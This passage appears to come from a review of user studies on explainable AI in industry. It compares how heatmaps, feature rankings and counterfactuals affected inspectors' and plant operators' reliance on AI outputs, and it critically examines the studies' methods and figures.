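| Fault reported, box on the fault | 47% | 19.3 | 5.0 | 32.7 | 1.9 |
| Fault reported, box in the wrong place | 10% | 17.2 | 27.4 | 29.3 | 54.1 |
| Fault missed, no box | 10% | 23.3 | 25.9 | 43.1 | 50.9 |
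| Intact mould passed, no box | 23% | 1.9 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| Intact mould reported as faulty, box on an intact bar | 10% | 7.9 | 8.1 | 9.5 | 6.7 |
| All images | 100% | 14.3 | 8.7 | 24.3 | 12.5 |

Overall, the boxes nearly halved the errors, and participants decided faster. Of the five situations, only those in the first two rows had significant changes in errors. A box on the fault almost eliminated errors in the second experiment, while a misplaced box made people miss more than half of the faults.

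When the box was misplaced, the AI's verdict was still right, but many participants looked at the box, saw an intact bar and concluded that the whole mould was fine. The bad explanation therefore caused under-reliance on the AI.

Müller and colleagues tracked participants' eyes to find out whether those who missed a fault had looked at it without recognising it or had never looked there. In the second experiment, a misplaced box reduced the time participants spent looking at the rest of the mould from 2.6 to 1.6 seconds. Their eyes landed on the fault in 54 per cent of these images, compared with 75 per cent without a box. When the box was in the right place, the figure rose from 74 to 94 per cent. The first experiment showed the same pattern with smaller differences.

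Most participants still searched the rest of the mould to some extent after seeing a misplaced box. The time they spent on this varied continuously across participants, and only a few stopped almost immediately. Their decisions were no faster overall than without a box, because they spent some of the time inspecting the box.

The boxes did not significantly help participants catch wrong verdicts. When the AI missed a fault, there was no box. When it reported a fault on an intact mould, participants already overruled it more than 90 per cent of the time. The box did make these decisions faster, cutting the average from 4.1 to 3.1 seconds in the second experiment, because a glance at the marked bar was usually enough. Checking only the marked bar is safe when the mould is intact, but a worker who does this could miss a real fault elsewhere.

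For every 100 faulty moulds that the AI reported in the second experiment, boxes in the right place prevented about 31 missed faults and misplaced boxes caused about 25. By a rough calculation, if people kept behaving this way, boxes would reduce missed faults as long as fewer than about 55 per cent of them were misplaced. In practice, workers would probably start ignoring the boxes well before that many were misplaced.

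These percentages may not apply in a factory. Two thirds of the moulds contained a fault, so participants had reason to keep searching, while an inspector who rarely sees a fault might stop sooner. The moulds were also unusually uniform. On a rough casting, a box around a harmless mark could persuade an inspector that it was a defect. Müller and colleagues point out that false alarms did more harm in earlier studies with ambiguous images.

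### What 68 studies of heatmaps found

The Siemens results are more favourable than most. In *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, Müller (2024) reviewed 68 user studies of image heatmaps, 47 of which compared people's performance with and without a heatmap. Of these 47 studies, 55 per cent found a benefit, 70 per cent found no effect and 30 per cent found a cost. The percentages add up to more than 100 because one study could report different results for different conditions or measures.

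Müller separates tasks in which people judge the AI, such as an engineer checking whether a model relies on the conveyor belt instead of the part, from tasks in which they judge the image, such as an inspector deciding whether the part has a crack. Heatmaps often helped people judge the AI, especially when it was wrong. They less often helped people judge the image, and did so only when the AI was right, which is consistent with the results from the chocolate moulds.

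Operators have to decide about a part and notice when the AI is wrong about it. A study in which engineers use heatmaps to find faults in a model therefore doesn't show that inspectors can use heatmaps to catch an individual wrong verdict.

Müller found no convincing evidence that heatmaps improve image classification in general, even for specialists. They usually did not help doctors with medical images or sonar experts looking for mines. In one study she reviewed, heatmaps helped doctors when a disease was present but also led them to diagnose it in healthy patients.

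Her explanation is that many of these tasks require more than knowing where to look. People who estimate someone's age from a photograph already know to look at the face, but they struggle to convert wrinkles into a number of years. When Chu and colleagues studied this task, heatmaps did not improve the estimates, and distorted heatmaps did not make them worse. In the chocolate experiments, by contrast, moving the box to the wrong place seriously harmed performance, because finding the fault was the difficult part.

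The review has little evidence on production-line inspection. Müller left out target-detection studies, the closest match to searching a board for a defect, because those she found could not separate the heatmap's benefit from the AI's. She also excluded simulated explanations, such as the boxes on the chocolate. Her literature search was in February 2024, before Senoner and colleagues published their results. At least 62 per cent of the reviewed studies used laypeople, and only about half reported a statistical analysis of performance.

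Heatmaps show promise for training. In two studies, people received heatmaps as feedback while learning to distinguish very similar categories, and then did better on a later test. Neither study took place in a factory, but a plant could similarly use heatmaps to teach new inspectors where a particular defect tends to appear.

### Locating a defect or understanding the model

Senoner and colleagues argue that heatmaps let workers use their own knowledge to check how the AI reached its prediction. A simpler interpretation is that the heatmap narrowed the workers' search to a small area, where they could see for themselves whether a component was missing. They did not need to know how the AI calculated its score.

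The chocolate experiments strongly support the simpler interpretation, because participants had no model to understand. Boxes placed by hand reduced errors from 33 to 2 per cent when they marked the fault. The eye movements also fit this interpretation, since participants looked at the fault more often when a box marked it and less often when the box was elsewhere.

Senoner and colleagues' own data point in the same direction. When they repeated the circuit board task with non-experts recruited online, heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 percentage points and the share of defects found by 11.3 points. For the factory workers, the gains were 7.7 and 11.0 points. If the benefit depended mainly on comparing the AI's reasoning with knowledge of circuit boards, the factory workers should have gained much more than the non-experts.

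The heatmap at Siemens was itself close to a defect detector, because it marked deviations from a faultless board. Senoner and colleagues say that it added no information from the AI's perspective, since the score was the same. But it did give the worker more information, by suggesting where the defect might be when a score such as 60 suggested only that something was wrong with the board.

The workers may still have learned something about the model. Some may have noticed, for example, that dust often lowered the score, and used this to dismiss later false alarms. Senoner and colleagues report no test of whether workers could predict the score of a new board, so their results do not show which of the two interpretations is right. A third group could help distinguish them by seeing the same scores and a mark from a separate defect detector, which would locate the defect without explaining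 the score. If this group did as well as the group with heatmaps, the benefit of the heatmaps would come from showing where the defect is.

The distinction matters when engineers choose what to display and how to test it. If inspectors benefit from being shown where the defect is, a heatmap that faithfully shows a model's reliance on the edge of the board could be worse for them than a plain box around the defect. The faithful heatmap would still be more useful to the engineer who has to correct the model.

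The benefit also depends on which parts the inspector sees. The Siemens workers looked at every board, including those with high scores. An inspector who reviewed only the 29 boards with low scores would not see the two defective boards that the AI had passed.

### Outputs that a worker cannot check by eye

Fok and Weld argued in 2023 that explanations improve decisions only when they help people verify the AI's output. Müller concludes that her review supports this view. The inspection experiments show that to verify an output in practice, workers must be able to find the relevant evidence and recognise what it means in the time available.

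Many outputs fail one of these conditions. Suppose a model rejects a casting because of a pore beneath the surface, and the heatmap marks the right place on an X-ray or ultrasound image. An inspector trained to read such images may be able to confirm the pore, but one who has only the casting and ten seconds cannot, however accurate the heatmap is. The explanation would still be useful if that inspector could set the casting aside and tell a technician where to measure it.

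Personnel selection advice is harder to check by looking than inspection advice. *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* (Cecil, Lermer and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments in which 1,403 participants, who were students and human resources employees, received correct and incorrect AI advice. Explanations did not offset the harm from incorrect advice. No part of an application shows whether the candidate will do the job well, so marking the parts that influenced the AI doesn't settle that question. *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2025), a meta-analysis covering many kinds of task, found that AI support with explanations improved performance, but that the explanations were not the decisive reason.

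A forecast is also difficult to check because the event has not happened yet. When a model predicts that a pump will fail in 40 minutes, the operator can't look at the failure. A feature ranking can still lead them to check the bearing temperature sensor, and if the sensor is faulty, they have a good reason to doubt the forecast.

If the sensor is working, the operator knows only that one of the model's inputs is correct. Even if the bearing is hot, the pump may still run until the end of the shift. To judge whether it will, the operator needs to know how this pump behaves when hot, or how often the model's earlier warnings came true.

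## What plant operators do with rankings and counterfactuals

Operators in process plants already judge where a process is heading by comparing it with earlier situations. Zhang, Methnani and colleagues studied this habit at two Swedish pulp and paper plants and then built an AI interface around it (*Designing Explainable and Counterfactual-Based AI Interfaces for Operators in Process Industries*, 2025).

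Between autumn 2022 and spring 2023, researchers observed and interviewed ten control-room operators for an hour each during their shifts. The study focused on the stage where a plant cooks wood chips to remove lignin, which binds the fibres together. The kappa value, which measures how much lignin remains in the pulp, was ideally 30, with some tolerance. When kappa drifted, operators had to judge whether it would stay in range and, if not, what to adjust.

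The operators first plotted the related sensors on one graph and looked back up to eight hours for a reading that had moved unusually. If they found none, they searched weeks, months or even a year back for a time when the same sensors had behaved similarly, and looked at what had worked then. A feature ranking might shorten the first search by suggesting which sensors to plot, and a list of similar past cases might shorten the second.

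### Five past cases and a sensor ranking

The prototype forecast kappa with a neural network trained on the plant's historical data. A graph showed the forecast and the target range, 27 to 32, as a green band. As counterfactuals, it also showed five past cases that resembled the current one but had kappa values inside the band. Zhang and colleagues borrowed the search through past data from CoMTE and the target band from ForecastCF, but left out the steps in which those methods alter the sensor readings.

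A bar chart ranked the sensors by weights the network itself computed, for both the current forecast and a past case the operator selected. Another panel plotted the current readings against those from the past case.

In February 2024, five operators at one plant tried the prototype. They explored the screen, answered questions about the graphs with a facilitator's help, and discussed what might have caused the forecast and what they would do about it. In a questionnaire afterwards, all five rated their understanding of the ranking at 6 on a seven-point scale, and four gave the same rating for the counterfactuals.

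Four of the five said both explanations together had helped them understand why the model made its predictions. When asked what had helped them find an adjustment, three chose the counterfactuals and one chose both. They used the two explanations less evenly than the first answer suggests. Nearly all used the comparison panel extensively, and some relied mainly on the past cases.

The answers about adjustments are hard to interpret because the prototype mislabeled some sensors. Zhang and colleagues found this too late to fix it, so they told participants to treat the prototype as a mock-up. An operator who thought the temperature had been higher in a past case may have been looking at a different sensor. The operators also made no real adjustments, so nobody could check whether their ideas would have brought kappa back into range.

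The past cases did not show the smallest change that would alter the forecast, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a past case had a higher cooking temperature, drier chips and slower production than the current hour. The operator would see three differences but not which of them would have been enough to change the forecast. One advantage is that all the readings in a past case really occurred together.

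Showing only cases with a good outcome can also mislead operators about whether an action helped. In a hypothetical set of 40 similar past cases, operators raised the temperature in 20, and kappa returned to the band in 12 of those. They left the temperature alone in the other 20, and kappa also returned to the band in 12. Raising the temperature apparently made no difference, but an operator who saw only five successful cases, three of them with a raised temperature, could easily conclude that it had worked. Including similar cases that ended badly would make this mistake less likely.

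### Why operators wanted dates and context

The operators wanted to know when each past case happened, whether its data came from process sensors or the laboratory, and what outside factors had affected the process. Some were dissatisfied when the past readings did not closely match the current ones.

These requests make sense because sensors do not record everything that affects the pulp. The plant may have similar readings at two different times but be cooking different wood, so an adjustment that worked the first time may fail the second. With a timestamp, an operator could check the shift log or ask a colleague what happened. Knowing the data source also helps, because a laboratory result may describe pulp that left the digester (the cooking vessel) some time earlier.

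The EXPLAIN Project's guidebook reports on a dashboard for a copper-processing plant that drew past trends over current ones. Seeing strategies that had worked before helped operators, but the overlaid curves could confuse them.

### Rankings in copper mining and papermaking

An earlier prototype offered rankings but no past cases. In *Human-Centered Explainable-Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Zhang, Brorsson and colleagues (2024) tested it with eight operators from copper mining and six from pulp production. The mining model predicted the result of flotation, which separates copper minerals from crushed ore. The dashboard showed the prediction, how heavily the model weighted each sensor, which moments it weighted most, and how accurate earlier predictions had been.

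Most operators did not understand the ranking at first glance. It still led them to open the highest-ranked sensors first, but those who knew less about AI often assumed that a high-ranked feature caused the predicted change, so they were puzzled that past kappa values ranked high in a forecast of kappa. This ranking is unsurprising for a forecasting model, because past values help predict future ones. If kappa is 31 now and rarely changes by more than 1 in an hour, the current value alone gives a good forecast for the next hour, though it doesn't explain why kappa is 31.

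The mining model also used features that operators do not work with, such as the day of the month. Some participants understood the ranking but disagreed with the model's priorities. The study did not establish whether the model or the participants were right.

The model could only forecast, but most participants also thought that it adjusted important features by itself to improve the results, and a few believed it could change the process directly, for example by adjusting the chemicals. The plants already had automatic controls that change valves and doses, and operators seem to have expected the same of the new system. Zhang and colleagues warn that an operator with this belief might wait for the system to act.

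The accuracy display had limited success. Some participants mistook its ranges for the limits within which kappa or copper recovery should stay. Even after the facilitators corrected this, participants generally did not use the figures to judge the forecast. Designers therefore cannot assume that operators will use a model's record just because it is displayed. The guidebook also reports that operators varied in how well they understood a forecast's uncertainty bands, although it still recommends showing uncertainty.

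Zhang and colleagues conclude that feature rankings alone were insufficient, because operators needed explanations suited to their experience and the situation. Their prototype did not include counterfactuals, so the study does not show whether counterfactuals would have answered the questions that rankings left open.

### Predicting a hidden forecast

In *Assessing Explainability in Time Series Models*, Brorsson, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether operators could use the explanations to predict the model's output. The researchers covered the forecast with a piece of paper and left the explanations visible. Each operator then pointed to where they thought the hidden curve would go and said how much the value would rise or fall.

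Only two of seven participants from pulp production and two of six from flotation used the ranking or the attention scores. The others read the sensors they normally rely on and predicted the process as they would on a shift. The four who used the explanations had shown a better understanding of them earlier in the session.

The group sizes do not match the rest of the paper, which lists six pulp operators and eight mining operators. Brorsson and colleagues do not explain the difference or give figures for how close the predictions came, so the result describes how operators approached the task, not how well they understood the model.

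Even if operators had predicted the model's output accurately, this would not necessarily have shown that they understood the model. If the model forecasts a kappa of 33 and the process is heading there, an operator can arrive at 33 from the usual sensors without knowing anything about the model. Predicting the model's output differs from predicting the process only when the model's forecast is wrong. Brorsson and colleagues therefore recommend a balanced mix of right and wrong forecasts in future tests.

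Operators had difficulty with the explanations partly because of habit, but also because of missing sensors. All eight mining operators struggled to find the information they needed. Follow-up questions showed that the interface lacked sensors they normally use, so the ranking could not direct them to those sensors.

### Locating a fault in a power plant

Operators at a German coal-fired power plant were more enthusiastic about rankings. Dix, Koltermann and colleagues built a dashboard for a model that detects abnormal conditions (*XAI for Anomaly Analysis by Power Plant Operators*, 2024). The model is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses sensor readings and tries to reconstruct them. It learned from normal operation, so it reconstructs abnormal readings poorly, and a larger error indicates a more abnormal situation.

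The dashboard derives two explanations from these errors. The feature ranking adds up each sensor's error over the period and shows it as a share of the total. The counterfactual plots the actual readings beside the reconstructed ones, which estimate how the sensor would have behaved normally. If a temperature reads 95 °C and the network reconstructs 80 °C, the operator sees both curves, and the gap adds to that sensor's share in the ranking. Dix and colleagues did not search for the smallest change that would make the model classify the situation as normal, which saved computation.

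Five operators, from trainees to people with decades of experience, rated each part of the dashboard from 0 to 4 in interviews of about 15 minutes. All five gave the ranking the highest rating because it would show where to send a field operator, who inspects equipment on site. Most also rated the comparison of actual and normal curves as "absolutely helpful". The existing control system did not show normal limits beside the readings, so operators had to look up the limits by hand.

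The pulp-mill operators had favoured counterfactuals for finding an adjustment, whereas the power-plant operators needed to locate a fault. This difference in task may explain the difference in preference, but the two studies also used very different "counterfactuals". One showed similar hours from the past, and the other showed an estimate of normal behaviour in the present. Each study had only five participants, and ratings were close to the maximum, so there is too little evidence to conclude that either explanation was better.

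The operators' comments are more informative than their ratings. They said that similar past anomalies would be most useful if someone had already found the cause and recorded it in the log book. They also asked for plain names instead of equipment codes, which inexperienced field operators might not understand. Dix and colleagues then added a tool that translates the codes. All five operators wanted the AI to raise alerts but never to intervene by itself.

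The operators were also wary of a button for rejecting false alarms. They worried that colleagues who relied too little on the model and always clicked "object" could teach it to stop reporting real anomalies, which would hide faults from everyone else.

The guidebook repeats the results from this power plant, so it does not independently confirm them. It also reports that users in electronics inspection appreciated a heatmap together with a picture of a faultless component, as in the Siemens experiment.

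### Trying an adjustment before making it

Operators in another pulp study preferred to propose the change themselves. For *eXplainable AI Interfaces With (and for) Expert Operators* (2025), Hashmati, Wärnberg and colleagues interviewed five operators, held design workshops with six, and tested the resulting interface with three others.

The researchers initially wanted to find ways for operators to give feedback to the model. In the workshops, operators doubted they would keep rating forecasts for long, because it would not help them run the process. They preferred a graph where they could add a planned adjustment or an outside influence, such as moisture in the wood chips, and see how the forecast changed. One operator in the final test said that "today we guess a lot" and that the graph would let them test ideas.

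Here the operator chooses a change and asks the software what kappa would result. This reverses the usual counterfactual search, in which the operator asks which change would bring kappa to 30. Letting the operator choose limits the suggestions to changes they know are possible on the shift.

The graph is only useful if the model correctly predicts the effects of actions, and a model trained on historical data can get these wrong. Cooking the chips longer or hotter removes more lignin and lowers kappa, but operators tend to do this when kappa is already too high, so more intense cooking may coincide with high kappa in the records. A model that learned this association could predict that more cooking would raise kappa, and an operator who followed the graph would then do the opposite of what was needed.

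The forecast could also be too short. Hashmati and colleagues write that adjustments typically take several hours to affect kappa, but the model in their recommended design forecasts only 90 minutes ahead. Many adjustments would therefore barely change the forecast shown on the graph, even if the model predicted their effects perfectly.

The three operators in the final test worked through invented scenarios on a clickable mock-up. They were generally positive, but the mock-up could not give them a wrong forecast in a real situation, so the test could not show whether they would notice one.

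### Trust and workload on a press line

*Effects of Artificial Intelligence Decision Support Systems on Operator Trust and Workload* (Apak, 2026) compared AI support with and without explanations and set out to measure decision quality. Three experienced operators from an automotive press line used a simulated control panel based on a month of hydraulic press data, with 14 variables such as piston pressure, oil temperature and vibration.

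One interface showed only warnings and error codes, while the other added the cause, an indication of confidence and a recommended action. Each operator dealt with the same four anomalies on both interfaces, for a total of 24 decisions. Apak recorded response time and accuracy, and measured workload and trust in automation with standard questionnaires.

According to the paper, operators made more effort and their trust varied more with the plain warnings, while with the explanations their trust was more balanced and they were more aware of the situation. The paper gives no scores, times or accuracy figures to support this. A table rates workload as "high" with unexplained AI and "low" with explanations, but its title calls the comparison conceptual, and the column for explained AI describes an ideal scenario.

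The abstract's claim that workload falls as automation increases also conflicts with the table, where the workload rating is higher with unexplained AI than with manual work. Apak describes the study as exploratory and cautions that the differences are not statistically validated.

Even a clear improvement would have been hard to attribute to the explanation. An operator who reads "replace the seal" can act correctly without understanding why the model gave the warning, so the recommended action alone could have improved decisions. The paper also does not state which interface the operators used first. If they started with the plain one, they had already seen all four anomalies before they used the one with explanations.

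### Overlapping samples and unmeasured interventions

Two of these studies almost certainly describe the same 14 people, so the research involves fewer operators than the number of publications suggests. Zhang and colleagues' mining and pulp study and Brorsson and colleagues' prediction test both report eight mining operators, one of them a woman, and six male pulp operators. Both show the same dashboard, and the mining and pulp study refers readers to the prediction test for details of the method.

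The samples may overlap further. The two pulp prototypes came from the same project with the same industrial partner, the forestry company Södra, and neither paper rules out that some operators tested both. In Hashmati and colleagues' study, two workshop participants match two interviewees in age group, sex, education and experience. At most 30 operators in the published samples tested a prototype or mock-up: 14 in mining and pulp, five at the later pulp-mill test, five at the power plant, three with the what-if graph and three on the press line.

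The evidence about working habits is fairly convincing despite the small samples, because researchers observed operators as well as questioning them. It supports displays that let operators compare several sensors and find earlier situations quickly. The evidence about preferences is weaker because participants in most studies saw several explanations at once, often beside a researcher who had helped design the interface. They also had no version without explanations for comparison.

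For practical reasons, none of the studies provides usable figures on whether explanations led operators to overrule more wrong outputs or choose better adjustments. In the mining and pulp study, researchers kept the prototype out of the control room because it might have interfered with the process. According to the guidebook, experienced operators are also hard to recruit and often too busy to take part in trials.

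Some of the systems have since moved closer to everyday use. ITEA's *Human-centric, explainable AI for process industries*, a summary of the EXPLAIN project, reports that one partner has launched a vibration-monitoring product and another uses a visual inspection tool internally. The summary gives no figures on whether users repair the right machines or catch more defects.

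## Controlled comparisons of counterfactuals and feature rankings

Operators at the pulp mill mostly credited counterfactuals with helping them find an adjustment, while those at the power plant gave feature rankings the highest ratings for locating a fault. Neither study measured whether the explanations improved decisions. Controlled experiments have compared the two kinds of explanation, but with therapists, students and people recruited online. The results are mixed, partly because participants did very different tasks.

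### The argument from contrastive questions

The case for counterfactuals starts from the idea that, in daily life, people usually want to know why one thing happened instead of another. *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) traces this argument to Miller and the psychologist Ruth Byrne. For example, a robot's operator wants to know why it stopped instead of driving the next screw. From a counterfactual, the operator learns that the robot would have continued if the vibration deviation had been 0.27. A ranking lists torque, vibration and temperature, but the operator still has to work out which of them would have had to change, and by how much.

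Supporters also expect counterfactuals to make people think harder. *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) cites an eye-tracking study in which people who heard a causal statement looked at one picture, while those who heard a counterfactual looked at several. Someone who keeps both the actual case and an alternative in mind may examine a decision more closely. *Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI* (Lee and Chew, 2023) applies this idea to AI errors, arguing that a feature ranking gives people information that supports the output, whereas a counterfactual makes them consider what would change it.

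Some psychological evidence is less favourable to counterfactuals. Warren and colleagues also cite a finding that people who reflect on an imagined bad event produce twice as many causal explanations as counterfactual ones. Thinking about alternatives takes effort that an operator dealing with several alarms may not be able to spare. People also seldom change continuous quantities such as time or speed when they imagine how an accident could have been avoided, and most sensor readings are continuous.

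A feature ranking can also be contrastive, because Shapley values compare the current case with a baseline. Counterfactuals might lose some of their advantage if the screen showed that baseline.

Warren and colleagues cite a review of 117 papers on counterfactual explanations, which found that only 21 per cent included any user testing.

### Catching wrong assessments of stroke patients

Lee and Chew tested whether counterfactuals help people notice an AI's mistakes. The participants were seven therapists, who had on average almost 13 years' experience in stroke rehabilitation, and ten students without such experience. They watched videos of stroke patients raising a hand to the mouth as if to drink, and judged how far the patient could move and whether the patient compensated with other parts of the body, for example by leaning back. After this first assessment, they saw the AI's score with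 an explanation and could change their minds.

Every participant used two versions of the system. One showed the three highest-ranked features, such as the range of elbow flexion, in a chart comparing the patient's affected and unaffected sides. The other added written counterfactuals stating how these features would have to change for the AI to give a different score. The experiment therefore tested adding counterfactuals to a ranking, not replacing the ranking with them.

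Each version came with eight cases, and the AI was wrong in five of them. The researchers chose the cases to include many errors because the model was much more accurate in ordinary tests. The table shows how the number of decisions changed when participants had counterfactuals as well as the ranking. The total in each cell follows from the number of participants and cases.

| Change with counterfactuals | Therapists | Students | All |
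|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs overruled | +11 of 35 | +28 of 50 | +39 of 85 |
| Right outputs followed | −6 of 21 | −4 of 30 | −10 of 51 |
| Right decisions in all | +5 of 56 | +24 of 80 | +29 of 136 |

According to the abstract, counterfactuals reduced over-reliance on wrong outputs by 21 per cent. That figure is the net gain in right decisions across all cases, shown in the bottom row as 29 of 136. Over-reliance itself fell by 46 percentage points, as participants accepted 39 fewer of the 85 wrong outputs. They also rejected ten more right outputs, which reduced the net gain to 29.

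The therapists became more sceptical of the AI in general. The share of wrong outputs they overruled rose by 31 percentage points, and the share of right outputs they followed fell by 29 points. This improved their results only because the AI was wrong more often than it was right. If the same changes applied to 100 outputs of which 10 were wrong, therapists would catch about three more errors and reject about 26 more correct outputs. Students would catch about six more errors and reject about 12 more correct outputs. These figures are only illustrative, since people would probably behave differently with a more accurate AI, but they show why the result may not carry over to a plant where the model is usually right.

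The before-and-after scores suggest a much smaller effect. On the cases with wrong outputs, the therapists' F1 score, an accuracy measure that reflects both misses and false alarms, fell by 8.6 points after they saw the AI with rankings and by 2.8 points with counterfactuals. The students' score fell by 18.0 and 14.0 points. The drops were therefore only about 6 and 4 points smaller with counterfactuals, which is hard to reconcile with gains of 31 and 56 percentage points in overruled errors. F1 scores and counts are not directly comparable, but participants may already have judged the cases in the counterfactual version more accurately before they saw the AI's output, in which case the explanations did not cause most of the 21 per cent.

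Participants also spent longer on each decision with counterfactuals, 75 seconds compared with 57. The extra time may have helped them as much as the content of the explanations did. An inspector who has ten seconds per part would not have that extra time.

Participants rated the version with only the ranking better on most measures, finding it more useful, less tiring and less frustrating, but their overall preferences were evenly split. Their average trust was 74 out of 100 with the ranking and 45 with counterfactuals. Lee and Chew consider the lower score better calibrated because the AI was right in only 37.5 per cent of cases. But participants rated whether they could trust the system, not how often it was right, and confusing text could also have lowered the score.

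### A larger test with no difference in reliance

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Silva, Schrum and colleagues, 2022) found no such effect with 286 people recruited online. Participants read short stories about imaginary people and answered multiple-choice questions about their preferences or actions. A virtual agent suggested an answer to each question, and five of its 14 suggestions in the main part of the experiment were wrong. One group saw no explanations, and seven others each saw a different kind. The feature ranking gave a relevance score to each detail of the story. The counterfactual gave the second most likely answer and described how the story would have to change for that answer to be the best one.

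The eight groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, trust, completion time or how often they accepted right or wrong suggestions. With about 36 people per group, the experiment could have missed moderate differences, but it should have detected an effect as large as the one in the stroke study's counts.

Participants' ratings of how well they understood the agent did differ. On a scale from 30 to 210, the average was 177 with counterfactuals, 167 with feature rankings and 158 without explanations. Among these three conditions, only the difference between counterfactuals and no explanation was significant. The ratings had a correlation of just 0.15 with accuracy, so a designer could learn little from them about which explanation led to better answers.

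The results may differ partly because the explanations were produced differently. Silva and colleagues wrote theirs by hand to support the agent's answer, even when that answer was wrong. In the stroke study, software computed the explanations from a real model. A model that misjudges a movement may produce a counterfactual that a therapist finds absurd, for example that the patient would have scored worse with a healthier elbow. The therapist then has a reason to doubt the model, which an explanation written to sound convincing does not provide. Neither experiment tested this possibility directly.

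Warren and colleagues describe another unsuccessful test, with a simulated app that recommended insulin doses. Users who received contrastive rules felt they understood the system better than those without explanations, but they were no better at predicting its advice and tended to follow that advice even when it was wrong.

### Choosing a change that the model cannot judge

Counterfactuals should be most useful when someone has to decide what to change. Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos tested this in *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (2025), using three experiments with about 100 online participants each. Participants acted as careers advisers for students whose internship applications had failed. Each student was rated from zero to five stars in each of four skills, and each course raised one skill by one star. The adviser could choose up to four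 courses over the next three semesters.

The student needed to succeed as soon as possible because they were struggling to pay the rent. Participants earned a bonus for each successful plan, and a larger one if the plan took less time. The model that decided on applications used only the skills, and neither it nor the explanations accounted for the course timetable. In some tasks, the timetable allowed the student to complete the suggested courses in two semesters. In others, the suggested courses took three, although a different successful combination took only two.

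In the first experiment, participants saw either a counterfactual or "reason codes". The counterfactual showed one set of ratings that the model would have accepted. The reason codes listed the three most important skills in order, similar to the lists lenders use to explain credit scores. The second experiment compared the reason codes with bars that also showed how much each skill mattered, and the third compared them with two counterfactuals side by side. The table gives the average number of semesters for successful plans.

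| Experiment and explanation | Successful plans | Semesters, timetable fits | Semesters, timetable conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: ranked list | 77.2% | 2.08 | 2.47 |
| 1: one counterfactual | 78.5% | 2.00 | 2.90 |
| 2: ranked list | 79.2% | 2.06 | 2.52 |
| 2: bars | 81.0% | 2.09 | 2.62 |
| 3: ranked list | 72.3% | 2.01 | 2.36 |
| 3: two counterfactuals | 88.1% | 2.00 | 2.95 |

Participants given a single counterfactual did not produce significantly more successful plans than those given the list. When the timetable conflicted with the counterfactual, their successful plans took longer, with an average of 2.90 semesters. Every successful plan took two or three semesters, so roughly nine in ten of theirs took three, compared with just under half for the list. Most participants copied the courses from the counterfactual, while those with the list more often moved on to the next skill when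 the most important one was not available soon enough.

Showing participants two counterfactuals raised the success rate by 16 percentage points compared with the plain list. It also helped them find faster plans when one of the two fitted the timetable, averaging 2.13 semesters compared with 2.34. When neither fitted, nearly everyone still followed one of them, and some participants wrote that they had no choice. The bars did not improve on the plain list and led to slightly slower plans when the timetable conflicted.

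Participants preferred the more detailed explanation in every experiment, by about three to one. In the first experiment they praised the counterfactual for its exact numbers, although those numbers had led many of them to a slower plan.

An operator could make the same mistake. For example, a counterfactual for a paper machine might suggest a lower speed when an order has to leave by the end of the shift, because the model has no data on orders. An operator who sees only the suggested speed may slow the machine and delay the order, while one who sees that speed, moisture and roller pressure all matter may try adjusting the moisture first. The researchers designed the timetables to create such conflicts, so the experiments show that counterfactuals can mislead in this way but don't measure how often they would in practice.

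The ranked list had two advantages that a plant's ranking may lack. It ordered the skills by how much one more star in each would add to an applicant's score, which is the skill's weight in the model's formula. A ranking by Shapley values may not put the most effective change first, as in the screwdriving robot example. Participants also knew that more stars were always better, whereas an operator who sees "reactor temperature" at the top of a list may not know whether to raise or lower it.

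Counterfactuals could do better in a plant than in these experiments, which limited what the explanations revealed because employers and banks don't want applicants to work out their rules. A plant has no such reason to hide its model from its operators. The operators could enter the deadline as a restriction and search again, or try their own adjustment and see the new forecast, as the pulp-mill operators requested.

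### Estimating a price and predicting the model

Röber and colleagues compared feature rankings with counterfactuals in an online experiment with 236 participants. An AI model estimated the prices of Dutch houses from ten features, such as living area and year of construction. One group saw no explanations, and the others saw a SHAP ranking, a point counterfactual or an interval counterfactual. The counterfactuals described how the house would have to differ for the model's estimate to be €50,000 lower. The intervals covered a tenth of each feature's range.

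The abstract calls this a within-subjects design, which would mean that every participant saw all four versions, but the text describes random assignment to one of four groups, which is a between-subjects design. Each participant completed many trials, and the analysis allowed for this. But the explanations were compared between different people, averaging 59 per group, so the comparison is less sensitive than a within-subjects one would have been.

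The experiment had three parts:

1. Participants saw 20 houses with the AI's estimate and their group's explanation. They estimated each true price and then learned what it was.
2. For another 20 houses, they saw only the features and estimated both the true price and the AI's estimate. Afterwards they saw the correct answers and the explanation.
3. For 30 more houses, they saw the features and chose whether to let the AI estimate the price or do it themselves. In half of these trials, three features were hidden.

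In the first part, all three groups with explanations made smaller errors than the group without. On the paper's standardised scale, the reduction was 0.10 for rankings, 0.12 for point counterfactuals and 0.16 for intervals. Only the reduction for intervals was statistically significant, and the kinds of explanation did not differ significantly from each other. The abstract's claim that intervals were clearly superior to the other explanations is therefore too strong. An effect of 0.16 can be significant when one of 0.12 is not, even if there is no real difference between them.

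Röber and colleagues interpret the smaller errors as better understanding of the model, but participants could also have reduced their errors by staying closer to the AI's displayed estimate. The second part tested understanding more directly by hiding that estimate, and no group predicted it significantly better than the others. Intervals seem to have helped people use an estimate without helping them predict how the model would value the next house.

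In the third part, the interval group let the AI decide significantly more often than the group without explanations, but only when all features were visible. This was probably sensible, because participants tended to make larger errors than the AI. However, they chose before seeing any estimate, so the result reflects their general confidence in the AI, whereas an operator has to decide whether to accept a particular forecast. The researchers also did not vary the AI's accuracy, so the experiment cannot show whether people with intervals would have relied less on a worse AI.

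Warren and colleagues found that counterfactuals helped people predict a system. In their experiment, 127 volunteers learned about an app that judged whether someone was over the alcohol limit for driving. The app used five features: units drunk, body weight, drinking time, sex and whether the stomach was full. During training, participants guessed the app's verdict on each person and then saw the correct answer. The answer came with a counterfactual (John would have been under the limit with three units instead of five), a causal explanation (he was over because he drank five units) or a plain statement of the result. Participants then judged new cases without help.

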